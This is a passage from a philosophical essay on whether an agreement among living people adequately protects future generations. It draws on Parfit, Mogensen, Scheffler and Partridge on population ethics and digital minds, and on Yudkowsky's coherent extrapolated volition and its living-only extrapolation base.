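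His point is especially damaging to an agreement among the living. Ruth, Tom and Joan are each full parties to it, and nobody suggests giving any of them less weight because they are unrelated. Being only distantly related to the living is therefore hardly a reason to give less weight to someone born 500 years from now.

Riedener therefore looks for a reason to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. He argues that acting for the sake of something we do not appreciate is inauthentic. His example is a Zen teacher who recommends meditation to her students but privately finds it tedious. In a million years, people's friendships, art and virtues may be so unlike ours that we cannot appreciate what makes their lives good. He also argues that benefiting them would add less meaning to our lives than benefiting our contemporaries does.

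Even if Riedener is right about a million years, his argument gives the residents little excuse. He is writing about people living ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, and he thinks we should probably do much more for them than we do. His argument is also most convincing for unfamiliar benefits. We may have no idea what music people will enjoy in 500 years, but we understand why being poisoned is bad. The possibility that people by then won't need to drink water is a reason to doubt that the harm will occur, but not a reason to care less about it if it does.

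### Private ties and public rules

Even if special ties entitle people to care much less about remote descendants, it does not follow that an agreement should reflect this. A father may spend his savings as he likes, including on his daughter's education and not a stranger's. But he may not give her extra points when he marks her exam, because marks are supposed to show what each candidate has earned. Principles of justice are more like the marks, because they settle what people are entitled to in the first place.

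People in 500 years will also have families, and they will have as much right to favour them as we have to favour ours. An agreement among living people reflects our partiality but not theirs. In the earlier example, a woman who shared ten units with a later person, and cared about that person half as much as herself, left about 3.3 units when she decided alone. If the later person also takes part in the decision, and cares half as much about her in return, the product is largest at five units each. Both people are still partial in this case, so the shares were unequal in the first case because only one of them had a say.

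A defender can reply that public rules often favour insiders. Governments spend more on their own citizens than on foreigners, and few people think this is always unjust. A generation may have a similar defence for keeping somewhat more of its wealth than strict impartiality would allow, especially if it is poor. But Cowen and Parfit thought that special ties could at most justify giving some people greater benefits, not giving less weight to grave harms. On this view, a man may feed his own child first, but he may not poison a stranger's well to save money for school fees.

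## People who will exist only if others decide so

The stranger whose well a father must not poison already exists, whatever the father decides, but the existence of most later people depends on what others decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people now alive can affect whether any later people will exist, how many, and which ones. The philosopher Greaves observes that advancing technology has given people far more influence over the chances that later generations will exist at all than they had through most of history.

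Someone can usually care about her descendants without knowing who they will be. But that concern may not settle how many there should be, or whether there should be any.

### Concern for whoever is born

Derek Parfit compared two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. Both deal with a rare condition that a mother can pass to her child. In one, doctors test pregnant women and treat the foetus. In the other, they test women before pregnancy and advise carriers to take a harmless treatment and wait at least two months to conceive. Each programme would prevent the same handicap in the same number of children.

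The first programme helps particular children who would otherwise have had the condition, but the second doesn't, because a woman who waits two months will have a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong person-affecting view, on which an act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than she would otherwise have been. On this view, a woman who refuses to wait harms nobody, since her child could not have been born later and free of the condition. Parfit thought this made no difference to how we should act.

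A woman who wants her child to be healthy, whoever that child turns out to be, reaches Parfit's conclusion without any theory of harm. Whichever child she has will fit the description "my child". The town's residents could favour the vault on the same basis. This is an advantage of indirect inclusion, because living parties can care about whoever comes to exist, while it is hard to give a seat to a particular person whose existence depends on what the meeting decides.

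Her wish can guide her in these cases because she will have a child either way. If she is deciding whether to have one, "my child" may refer to nobody. If she might have one child or three, wanting each to be healthy doesn't determine how many she should have.

### Two grandchildren, four or none

Suppose a couple have a farm, grown children and no grandchildren yet. If they pass the farm on in ten years, they will have two grandchildren, each with a welfare of 10, on a scale where 0 means a life with as much bad in it as good. If they pass it on now, their children will start families sooner, and they will have four grandchildren, each with a welfare of 7. If they sell the farm and spend the money, they will have no grandchildren. No grandchild would be born in more than one of these cases, and everyone now alive is equally well off in all of them.

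| | Two at 10 | Four at 7 | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of grandchildren | 20 | 28 | 0 |
| Average welfare of grandchildren | 10 | 7 | no average |
| Grandchildren who will exist in every case | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The couple will prefer two grandchildren to four if they care about the average, and four if they care about the total. If they care only about people who will exist whatever the couple do, they have no basis for ranking the outcomes, because no grandchild is certain to exist. If one grandchild were certain to exist in both the smaller and the larger family, they would prefer the smaller family for her sake and give no weight to her possible siblings and cousins.

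A couple could love their grandchildren and have any of these preferences. The formula for a parent's concern, V(0) = u(0) + b·u(1) + …, doesn't determine which one they have either, because u(1) could be the next generation's total welfare or its average. So someone who says that living people care about their descendants still has to specify what they care about.

Neither the total nor the average is obviously the right measure for the couple to care about. If they could have a third grandchild with a welfare of 9 besides the two at 10, the average would fall to about 9.7, so they would have a reason to avoid having her if they cared about the average, although her life would be good and nobody else would lose anything. If they cared about the total instead, they would prefer twenty-one grandchildren at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, to two at 10.

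The choice of how many children to have matters more as time passes. If each couple in one population has two children and each couple in another has three, and all of them survive and have families, the second population will be about 58 times as large as the first after ten generations. Someone who cares about total well-being could then prefer the second population even if its members were far worse off.

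### Saving when the population is not fixed

The farm is a small-scale example of saving for later generations. Mogensen argues in *The good news about just saving* that savings choices generally affect which people exist, how many there are, or both. After enough generations, two different savings policies may lead to populations with no one in common.

It is harder to imagine an assembly of all generations choosing a policy when that choice affects who will exist, as Brandstedt also found. Mogensen points out that perhaps only the first generation would exist under every policy. If the assembly admitted only people whose existence did not depend on its decision, it might contain only that generation.

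Rawls's later rule has a similar difficulty. It requires the parties to choose a savings principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. But each of them would almost certainly not exist if earlier generations had saved differently. They might therefore want those generations to have saved exactly as they did, and any history of saving would then count as just, however little people had saved.

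Mogensen thinks the parties can avoid this if they follow *evidential decision theory*, on which people should choose the option they would most like to learn they will choose. On *causal decision theory*, they should instead choose the option that can be expected to cause the best result. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. But taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that it contains the $1,000,000.

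The parties' choice to save is also favourable evidence about what they inherited, since they can assume, as Hubin noted, that their predecessors complied with the savings principle they choose. But it gives them no further evidence that they exist, because they are already certain of that, so they have no reason to favour the particular history that produced them.

Mogensen attributes a stranger problem to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If the parties can choose a principle under which the first generation consumes everything and leaves no descendants, they may infer that they are the first generation, because later people could not decide whether they themselves will exist. They would then choose this principle, since it gives them the most to consume. Concern for descendants does not obviously prevent that choice, because a party who only wants any descendants she has to live well can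 satisfy that wish by having none.

Mogensen replies that the inference holds only if the parties think their choice causes later generations to exist. If they treat it purely as evidence, they can ask which news they would rather receive. Suppose members of the first generation would have 20 units each if they consumed everything. If every generation saves, there are ten generations of equal size, with 10 units for each member of the first and 40 for each member of the other nine. A party who chooses to consume everything learns that she has 20 units. A party who chooses to save learns that there are ten generations and that she could belong to any of them, so her expected share is 37 units.

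This works for a party who chooses by expected amounts. But Rawls's parties are supposed to be very cautious. A party who looked only at the worst position she might occupy would compare 10 with 20 and still choose to belong to the only generation. Even a party who prefers to save does so because she may be one of the later, richer people, and she gives no weight to what anyone would miss by never existing.

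### Minds made to order

Unlike descendants, some future minds may have no ancestors who might care about them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future in which no human organisms remain but computers run billions of minds originally copied from scans of people. Someone might think of a copy of her own mind, or her daughter's, as a kind of relative. But engineers might design other digital minds from scratch, and these might not resemble any mind we know. Copying either kind could be cheap and reliable.

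Philosophers disagree about whether designed minds would matter morally. According to Mogensen, many think that anything capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience matters in its own right, and some think that consciousness or preferences are enough. If designed minds had none of these, most of the problem would disappear.

Suppose a company has 1,000 artificial minds made to run water systems, and these minds can suffer. It can run them gently, giving each a welfare of 2, or harshly, giving each a welfare of −2. The harsh setting gets more work done, which benefits the owners by 1 unit per mind. Compared with the gentle setting, it leaves the minds 4,000 units worse off in total and the owners 1,000 units better off. If the minds' interests count directly and equally, the company should choose the gentle setting. If their interests count only through living people's concern for them, the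 company will choose it only if the people who decide value each unit of the minds' welfare at more than a quarter of a unit of their own.

That is little concern, and we would expect it from a parent, but these minds have no parents. The gradual mixing of families does not help them either, because Ruth has no reason to expect that any of the company's minds will be her descendants.

People do care about beings unrelated to them, including animals, so some might object to the harsh setting. But Mogensen notes that some people see our treatment of animals as a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds that we viewed mainly as tools. Designed minds would depend entirely on this more general concern because they have no family, whereas a child whose parents neglect her may have a grandmother or an uncle who steps in.

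### An infertile world

A defender of indirect inclusion can answer that living people care about more than their descendants. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that people also want humanity to continue, and want this more than they realise. He uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

Samuel Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Few people would dismiss this on the grounds that they would already be dead, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher can work happily on a cure that she expects others to complete after her death, but the work has much less point if everyone else will die within a month of her.

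But this asteroid would also kill your family and friends, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler removes that factor by using P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years but everyone can live a normal lifespan. People in the novel still become apathetic and depressed, and even music, food and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler finds the main idea plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, although he thinks they would still want relief from pain and value their friends.

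Scheffler considers two selfish explanations for why people would be upset to be the last generation. The first is that they would have nobody to look after them in old age. He replies that the prospect would still seem catastrophic if robots could keep them comfortable. The second is that they would be upset only because they had expected humanity to go on. He doubts that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would feel any better, and thinks they might never have had much confidence in their activities.

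If Scheffler is right, concern for future people extends well beyond the family, because the people whose absence would be so distressing are strangers with "no determinate identities". He also deliberately avoids making parenthood central. Joan, who has no descendants, may care as much as Ruth does about whether anyone will be alive in 200 years.

Scheffler goes further and concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We know that everyone now alive will die and do not treat this as an emergency, but we would treat universal infertility as one. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, shows that this conclusion does not follow. He imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she can survive on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges too, she will die.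 This does not mean the oranges were worth more, since she could equally have lost them first and survived on the apples. People in the infertile world face both their own deaths and the absence of any successors, so their despair does not show which loss is worse.

Hiller also points out that people in James's novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, so selfishness explains part of the social collapse. He thinks how much we value future generations is a question for social science.

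He is right about the comparison, but the defender needs only the weaker claim that living people want successors and would give up something to have them. Writing in Boston Review, a reviewer of Scheffler's lectures finds demoralisation at the thought of doomsday understandable whatever you feel about your own death, because doomsday would be a second catastrophe. That seems right, although we should treat it as tentative. Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react to circumstances nobody has faced, and he does not claim that everyone shares these attitudes.

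### A need for something that outlasts us

Scheffler's evidence comes from a novel and thought experiments. Partridge reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. He argues that healthy people need "self transcending concern", which is concern for people, places, causes and institutions that they hope will flourish after they die.

Partridge gives several reasons for thinking this need is basic. When something matters to us, he says, we come to see its importance as a quality of the thing itself, so we want it to last whether or not we are there to enjoy it. A woman who has spent thirty years building up a school does not want it to close when she dies. Knowing they will die, people also try to extend their influence through wills and endowments such as the Nobel Prize. Following the philosophers George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, he adds that we acquire our sense of self through language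 and dealings with others, so a self with no interest in anything beyond it would be badly impoverished. He thinks we see the result in alienated people, who feel powerless and find nothing worth doing.

Partridge uses this need to replace Rawls's assumption about heads of families. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties know that they will care about some lasting cause, though not which one, and that it will need resources and just institutions. They would therefore want to keep both available to later generations, as far as the rights of the living allow. The principle has no fixed time limit and applies to adults without children as well as to parents.

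Partridge's psychological claim is plausible but not well established. He offers it as a sketch, and an alienated person may be unhappy because she has no friends or no control over her work, not because she has no stake in the distant future. The need he describes is also broader than a wish for successors. A school needs pupils, but someone whose lasting concern is a wilderness might be happy with far fewer people. Partridge himself mentions people whose concern for future people leads them not to have children, because they worry about overpopulation or about passing on a genetic disorder.

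### What a wish for successors leaves open

If living people feel as Scheffler and Partridge suggest, an agreement among them would be unlikely to let humanity die out. In the farm example, if only the grandchildren could carry humanity on, anyone who wanted successors would rank the outcome with no grandchildren last.

Humanity's survival usually does not depend on whether these particular people come to exist. The couple can have no grandchildren and still expect humanity to continue through other families. Likewise, closing the town's valley for good would not end humanity, so the residents cannot decide whether to close it based only on a wish for humanity to survive.

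Concern for descendants also gives little guidance on how many people there should be. Either two or four grandchildren would continue a family line. A world of a hundred million people could keep up cancer research, music and philosophy, perhaps as well as a world of ten billion. Scheffler remarks that few people who learned that an asteroid would destroy the Earth would add up the joys and sufferings it would prevent before deciding whether to be dismayed. This suggests that people who want humanity to continue are not simply trying to maximize total welfare.

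The wish for successors does involve some concern for how later people fare. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, says that our attachments give us reasons to want human generations to continue indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". But suppose the living could leave later people at a welfare of 10 by giving up 30 units themselves, or at 3 by giving up 5. Humanity would continue either way. Someone who wanted her successors to flourish would prefer to leave them at 10, but whether she would give up the extra 25 units depends on how much weight she gives their welfare, which her wish for successors does not determine.

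People's desire for successors can even work against those successors. Scheffler thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, though we would want humanity to survive even if its values changed. The founder of a strict religious community, for example, may want it to last for centuries, while children born into it may want to leave. Her desire for the community to last then gives her a reason to make leaving difficult.

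Made-to-order minds gain the least from being included indirectly. Scheffler thinks that if human beings disappeared, a new species of nonhuman persons taking our place might provide "some consolation", depending on what the species was like and how its history was connected with ours. People have even less need of such successors if humans carry on too. The company's 1,000 minds will probably have to rely on people caring about their suffering, because hardly anyone will look to them to carry on a tradition.

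### Whether anyone is wronged by not existing

Many philosophers would deny that the lack of guidance on numbers is a gap in living people's concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that anyone has a right to exist as such, and argues that preventing someone's existence does not harm her. On this view, if the couple sell the farm, no grandchild will exist to complain.

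This view deserves a lot of weight because most people already accept it in ordinary life. A couple who decide against a second child may regret it, but they have not treated that child unfairly. It would also be hard to include merely possible people as parties. Levine and colleagues' formula multiplies the parties' gains, and no arrangement could create everyone who might have existed. If never existing counted as gaining nothing, every arrangement would therefore score zero.

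A defender of indirect inclusion can therefore say that where living people's concern gives no answer, no answer exists. By the same reasoning, if everyone alive freely decided to have no children, they would wrong no one who was never born. On Scheffler's view, this would still be a catastrophe because it would deprive the living of much that they value. But a generation that no longer cared about having successors would not suffer that loss, just as Hubin's indifferent society had no duty to save.

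Some people find it hard to accept that an agreement among the living would ignore possible good lives. Mogensen reports that some philosophers think extinction would be terrible mainly because so many good lives might otherwise be lived, while others think humanity itself is worth conserving. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Anyone who criticises the agreement for this has to take a side in the dispute.

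People ordinarily believe that prospective parents have no duty to create a child because she would be happy, but do have a duty not to create one who would be miserable. Many writers have discussed this asymmetry since a 1967 paper by the philosopher Jan Narveson. If the four grandchildren would each have a welfare of −7, the couple could not defend having them by saying that nobody has a claim to exist, because the children, once born, would have something to complain about.

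The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the complaint with a *threshold* notion of harm, on which creating someone can harm her if her life falls below a certain level, even though she would not otherwise have existed. Who has a complaint then depends on the level. If it is 8, the four grandchildren at 7 have a complaint, although their lives are worth living, and the two at 10 do not. If it is 5, nobody has a complaint in any of the three original cases. Either way, the couple have no duty to prefer two happy grandchildren to none.

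Parents usually respect the asymmetry without being told to. Most would not knowingly have a child whose life would be full of pain, and grandparents would not want them to. The company that orders 1,000 minds and runs them harshly has no such feelings to restrain it. The argument that nobody is wronged by not existing does not excuse the company, because the minds it switches on do exist, and their lives contain more bad than good.

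## Why coherent extrapolated volition asks only the living

If engineers one day build a machine far more intelligent than any person, the goals they give it may shape the lives of everyone born afterwards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a machine should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer. By "humanity" he means the people alive at the time, so the calculation initially leaves out future people, although living people's wishes could later lead to their inclusion.

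### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky distinguishes what someone decides from what he calls their *volition*. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred decided on box A, but his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond.

For humanity, the machine would start with a model of each living person's mind, detailed enough to predict how that person's wishes would change under four improvements. People would know more, so a resident who voted for the clay pit because she thought clay never leaks might change her vote. They would think faster, as if she had spent a year on a question instead of five minutes. They would be "more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would not count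 the wish to kill as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because someone who argues with others for years will reach different conclusions from someone alone in a padded cell.

The machine would then look for agreement among these improved wishes. It would be slower to act on wishes that it could not predict reliably, that contradicted one another, or that people as they are now would not understand. It would consider how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. In a group of 100, ten people who each cared 7 units about preventing something would have more influence than sixty who each cared 1 unit about having it, because their total would be 70 units against 60. The machine would also need less agreement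 to prevent something than to bring it about.

Where people's wishes diverged, coherent extrapolated volition would leave the choice open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page explaining the proposal, with a later note by Yudkowsky, uses pizza as an example. Nearly everyone might want not to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, yet disagree about toppings. The AI should then protect people from the machine and let them choose their own toppings.

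The first result may also change the procedure. Yudkowsky sums up the request to the machine as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." That code might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or something other than an AI. While writing the paper, he came to doubt that his rules for weighing agreement belonged in the first version, because people might never agree strongly enough to adopt better ones. He also considered letting one broad-minded person, the "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and approve it or stop the machine. Arbital adds a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish.

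Nobody could carry out this plan today. Arbital recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals, and warns against attempting it with the first such system.

### Humanity as it exists today

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose wishes the machine extrapolates. Yudkowsky would start with "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. The living could admit future people in the same way, or appoint someone to speak for them.

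Yudkowsky thinks at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the living, although future generations may rethink them. He says he values the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" still to come, and that these might seem to matter far more than the six billion people then alive. But he thinks the living "carry the seed complexity", which seems to mean that whatever later people value will grow out of what people value now.

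This is a good reason to study living people to learn what human beings value, but a weaker reason to count only their wishes. A child's values come largely from her upbringing, but we don't conclude that her parents' wishes can stand in for hers.

Extrapolation gives later people some protection that an ordinary vote among the living would not. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who need to program a superintelligence. If they wrote in their own values, they might commit every later generation to glorious death in battle. They could avoid this by telling the machine to find out what they would want if they knew more and had heard more arguments. We may be making mistakes as serious as theirs, so the same procedure could save our descendants from living by our present opinions.

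Arbital gives two reasons against having the machine predict what people will think in a thousand years and follow that. The machine's own actions would affect what they think, and without its help people might accidentally alter their brains so that they felt nothing but bliss. The first seems to be the best reason for starting with the living, though Arbital does not present it as a reason for leaving anyone out. A machine that had to satisfy the wishes of whoever will be alive in 500 years could do so by bringing about a population that liked whatever it had already done. It could not do this with people whose wishes it had recorded before it acted.

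The argument applies more to wishes that the machine can shape than to basic interests. The machine might raise people who do not mind drinking from a poisoned well, but the water would still make them ill.

### Arbital's reasons, applied to the unborn

Arbital lists reasons for leaving mammals, other intelligent species and the dead out of the base. It does not discuss future people separately, but we can ask how well each reason applies to them.

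Arbital says that if we ought to care about mammals, our extrapolated wishes will include having the machine protect them, and if we ought not to, putting them in the base would build a mistake into the system. The same reasoning applies to the unborn. If thinking clearly leads people to care about the seventeenth generation, they will want the vault, and perhaps votes for that generation too.

How convincing this is depends partly on what makes something right. Arbital adds that if our extrapolated wishes do not favour including mammals, including them was not right in the first place. This assumes that our extrapolated wishes determine what is right. Someone who thinks a girl born in 2300 has a claim to clean water, whatever anyone now alive would want on reflection, will reject that assumption.

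A more practical concern is that including future people from the start could be a mistake that is hard to undo. If a trillion future people each had the same vote as each of Yudkowsky's six billion, the living would have about 0.6 per cent of the votes and could not easily reverse the decision. If only the living are included at first, they can still vote to add others later. Yudkowsky similarly prefers a collective procedure to one that gives each individual their own wish, on the grounds that people could move from the first to the second but not back.

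Leaving people out can be irreversible too. If the living use up a resource in the first round and admit future people in the second, the new voters cannot get it back. Yudkowsky hopes to limit this danger, since he expects the machine to provide only "emergency first aid" and not to decide humanity's future in detail. But he also guesses that its successor will have a built-in bill of rights, which might bind humankind permanently, even if people later changed their minds. A permanent ban on torture would probably be good for later generations, but a permanent rule about property might be less welcome to them.

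#### Alien wishes and missing minds

Arbital also raises the concern that animals and other intelligent species may have wishes we would find appalling. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be to rule over other suffering animals. An intelligent alien species might have extrapolated wishes as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's.

The possibility of alien wishes is hardly a reason to exclude the next few generations, who will learn their languages and many of their values from people now alive. Arbital says the dead are less likely to have alien wishes than the other groups it considers, and people born in the next century should be at least as familiar to us as people who died in the last one. The objection is stronger for people living a million years from now, or for minds that engineers design from scratch.

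Future people pose a different problem from the dead and animals because the machine has no existing mind to model. In Yudkowsky's words, it has to "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self", and an unborn person has no current self. He also worries that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be a person. If so, the machine might have to create a merely possible person to find out what that person would want.

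Even so, it might be possible to estimate future people's wishes roughly. Yudkowsky wants to predict the wishes of a population, and he thinks very crude models of individuals might predict some of those wishes correctly. If the first attempt failed, he would consider extrapolating the wishes of an "idealized generic human" or of an imaginary civilisation. People in an imaginary civilisation, like future people, don't have current selves. If their extrapolated wishes could guide a machine, an estimate of what people born in 2100 will want presumably could too.

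#### People who cannot protest

Arbital acknowledges that the appeals to reflection and to alien wishes prove too much, because the machine's builders could also use them to exclude everyone else. They could argue that if they ought to care about the rest of humanity, their own extrapolated wishes would include that concern, and that other people's wishes might contain something horrible.

Stopping at the living therefore needs another justification, and Arbital appeals to fairness and cooperation. Living people can object to the project or withdraw their support. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us," and nonhuman mammals are not sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead or getting angry with anyone who tries to take over the world.

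The unborn can't withdraw their support either, so this reason applies fully to them. Unlike Szilard, they will one day be able to complain. If the machine can still change course by then, its builders have some reason to anticipate those complaints. If it can't, the complaints will come too late to matter. So on this argument, the more completely the first decision binds later people, the less reason its makers have to consider them.

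Arbital expects people who care about animals to use their own influence to protect them. Suppose the town's 100 residents each have 10 votes to spread over several issues. Ten residents care about the leak in 500 years and cast all their votes for the vault, while the other ninety each cast one vote for the clay pit. The vault wins by 100 votes to 90. Indirect inclusion succeeds here, but the ten have no votes left for their school or hospital. If the future residents had their own votes, the ten could have used some of theirs on other issues. Arbital regards this burden as fair because not everyone agrees that the excluded group should count. A defender of the unborn could answer that nobody has to give up influence over the hospital to stop a neighbour from poisoning living people.

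### Infants and people born a week later

Arbital includes infants, uncontacted tribes and any revivable cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death), though none of them can support or oppose the project. Arbital argues that ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems worse than ignoring those of the dead. It adds that the people in these groups will "actually be present in the future", that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and that including every living person keeps the boundary simple.

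Most of these considerations also support including people who will be born later. If the machine records everyone's wishes on a Tuesday, a girl born on Monday is included in the base but her cousin, born a week later, is not, although both will live in the world that the machine helps to shape. Their grandparents might well object to the cousin's exclusion.

The girl's mind gives the machine little more information than her cousin's does. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old's mind does not contain the idea of growing into an adult, and that this idea comes from "genes and human parents". An infant extrapolated separately might become something very strange. He expects adults to want infants to grow up normally, so the girl depends on adult concern even though she is in the base. The machine has to model her upbringing to estimate her adult wishes, much as it would for a child not yet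 conceived.

Somebody will almost certainly be alive in 200 years, and that person will be "present in the future" whoever she is. A defender of asking only the living could object that who she is depends on what the machine does, while the girl is already a particular person. Even so, the unborn resemble infants more than they resemble dead people such as Szilard, because a poisoned well could still harm them.

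Of the reasons for including infants, only the simplicity of the boundary counts against including the unborn. "Everyone now alive" is easy to state and, apart from a few cases such as cryonics patients, easy to apply. "Everyone who will ever live" is almost as short, but nobody can identify all the people it covers.

### The parent who wants more votes

A simple rule for whom to include is useful because people might otherwise fight over who controls the machine. Arbital calls the living a *Schelling point*, an option that people can expect one another to settle on because it stands out. Rawls also made his parties contemporaries, but mainly because he wanted a way of reasoning that anyone could adopt at any time.

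A commenter on the Arbital page challenges the claim that the living stand out. The commenter imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for everyone alive, and four people who disagree with her. Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to depend on people's present influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, demands weight for "the people who would have existed in future generations". The commenter doubts that any of these proposals stands out strongly enough to end the argument.

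Evelyn could be seeking more influence for her own family. If each family got votes for its descendants, estimated from its children alive now, Ruth's four children would give her line about four times as many votes as Tom's one child would give his, and Joan would have good reason to object. But families mix, so giving votes to everyone born in 500 years would do little for Evelyn's family in particular.

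Her proposal is still harder to apply than Alice's, because "would have existed" presumably means would have existed without the machine, and nobody knows how many people that would be. A later reply on the page points the commenter to new sections on selfish majorities and on whom to include, but those sections don't address Evelyn's demand.

The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it might be more natural to give each person just enough influence to keep them from defecting. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get more than under equal votes, because they can do more to obstruct an agreement. The unborn would be worse off, because they cannot obstruct anything.

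### A coalition of people with power

In 2025, one participant in an online discussion defended the living-only base entirely on such grounds. The discussion followed *Moral Alignment*, a post arguing that developers should align AI with the good of all sentient beings. Its author had assumed that animals would "get brought along because humans care about them", but came to worry that many people do not seem to care much about factory-farmed animals or shrimp. Relying on parents to protect their remote descendants raises a similar worry.

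The defender replied that the post's supporters were confusing morality with game theory. On this view, humans are in the base because they are a natural coalition that ultimately controls what future AI systems care about. Membership reflects whom one has to coordinate with to get the machine built and is "not about 'moral status'". The defender thought animals would still receive a share of the future, because at least one person in the base would very likely care about them.

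The same argument could apply to future people, and far more people care about their descendants than about shrimp. But future people's interests may still get only a small share of the influence. If everyone had equal influence and only one person in a hundred cared about the seventeenth generation, at most a hundredth of the total influence would support that generation's interests.

Another participant objected that a bargain based on power would give far too much weight to heads of state and employees of AI companies. The defender answered that equal weight for all living humans is the easiest arrangement to agree on, and that quarrelling over the details could lead to a disastrous race for control. A sceptic thought a deal among a few powerful people was much more likely. Such a deal could be better or worse for later generations than equal weight, depending on what those few people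 wanted.

The coalition view is realistic about who will probably get a say, but it doesn't easily explain why the base includes infants and uncontacted tribes, since nobody needs their cooperation to build anything. If they are included because their relatives would object to leaving them out, people who expect to have grandchildren can object to leaving those grandchildren out too. If the reason is that excluding them would be unfair, then the coalition's power is not the only thing that matters, and we have to ask whether it is fair to leave out the unborn.

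The coalition view also covers only part of Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2004. He wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the machine, but he also said that he valued the lives and liberties of the people then alive and hoped to defend the future of humankind. Neither of these last two reasons depends on who has the power to obstruct him.

### What AI developers say

Companies that train AI systems also have to say whom those systems should benefit, though they are not carrying out Yudkowsky's proposal. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, treats human safety and human rights as paramount. Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution*, asks its model Claude to care about the people it deals with and about "humanity as a whole".

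"Humanity" can mean everyone now alive or everyone who will ever live, and these statements fit either reading. Anthropic's document comes closer to the concerns of later people when it says that humanity needs to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" during the transition to powerful AI, because people born afterwards would have to live with those mistakes. But someone who cared only about the living could also want to avoid them.

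Anthropic and OpenAI share some of Yudkowsky's reluctance to fix a morality in advance. Anthropic expects parts of its constitution to look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and intends to revise it. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This leaves more decisions to the people who give the instructions, all of whom are alive.

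## Whether better-informed people would care enough

Yudkowsky's machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on their answers to surveys. A defender of indirect inclusion can therefore reply to the evidence that concern fades with distance in time. That evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes thinking about lives many years away, and they might give later generations enough weight once they understood what was at stake.

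### Mistakes that knowledge would correct

The woman asked to give up 10 units for a sea wall might have two reasons to refuse. If she gives later people's welfare a fifth of the weight of her own and sees only a one-in-five chance that anyone will maintain the wall, she will count its 40 units of benefit as only 1.6. If she learned that the wall was certain to last, she would count the benefit as 8 units and still refuse. Her neighbour has the same doubts about maintenance but cares about later people as much as about himself. The same news would raise his figure from 8 to 40, and he would agree to give up the 10 units.

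So better information helps future people when doubt is the obstacle to helping them, as it often seems to be. Many of the Americans who always chose to save lives now explained that technology would provide other ways to save people later. Better information would make them more generous if they are wrong about this and less willing to give anything up if they are right, though in that case later people would also need less from them.

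Some knowledge may weaken people's concern for their descendants. A resident who thinks fondly of the family she will have in the valley in 300 years may not realise how many other people alive today will share those descendants. When she learns this, she might conclude that everyone in the valley will be partly hers, or that nobody there will be hers in any sense that matters, and either conclusion is consistent with the facts.

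It is also unclear how much of what moves people counts as knowledge. The machine could tell a simulated resident that forty people will fall ill in 500 years, or it could have her imagine one of them, a six-year-old boy, through every day of his illness. Imagining the boy would probably make her more concerned. But the machine could also show her, just as vividly, the school that the town will never build if it pays for the vault. Yudkowsky leaves such details of the extrapolation open, and they could determine the result.

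### Preferences that survive reflection

Reflection can expose inconsistency. Yudkowsky uses the word "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, like those of a man who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Some discounting is muddled in much the same way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes someone who has resolved to swim but balks at entering the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute, which is absurd in any other context. A town can similarly keep planning to start building a vault next year, and its residents would probably regret the delay if they thought about it.

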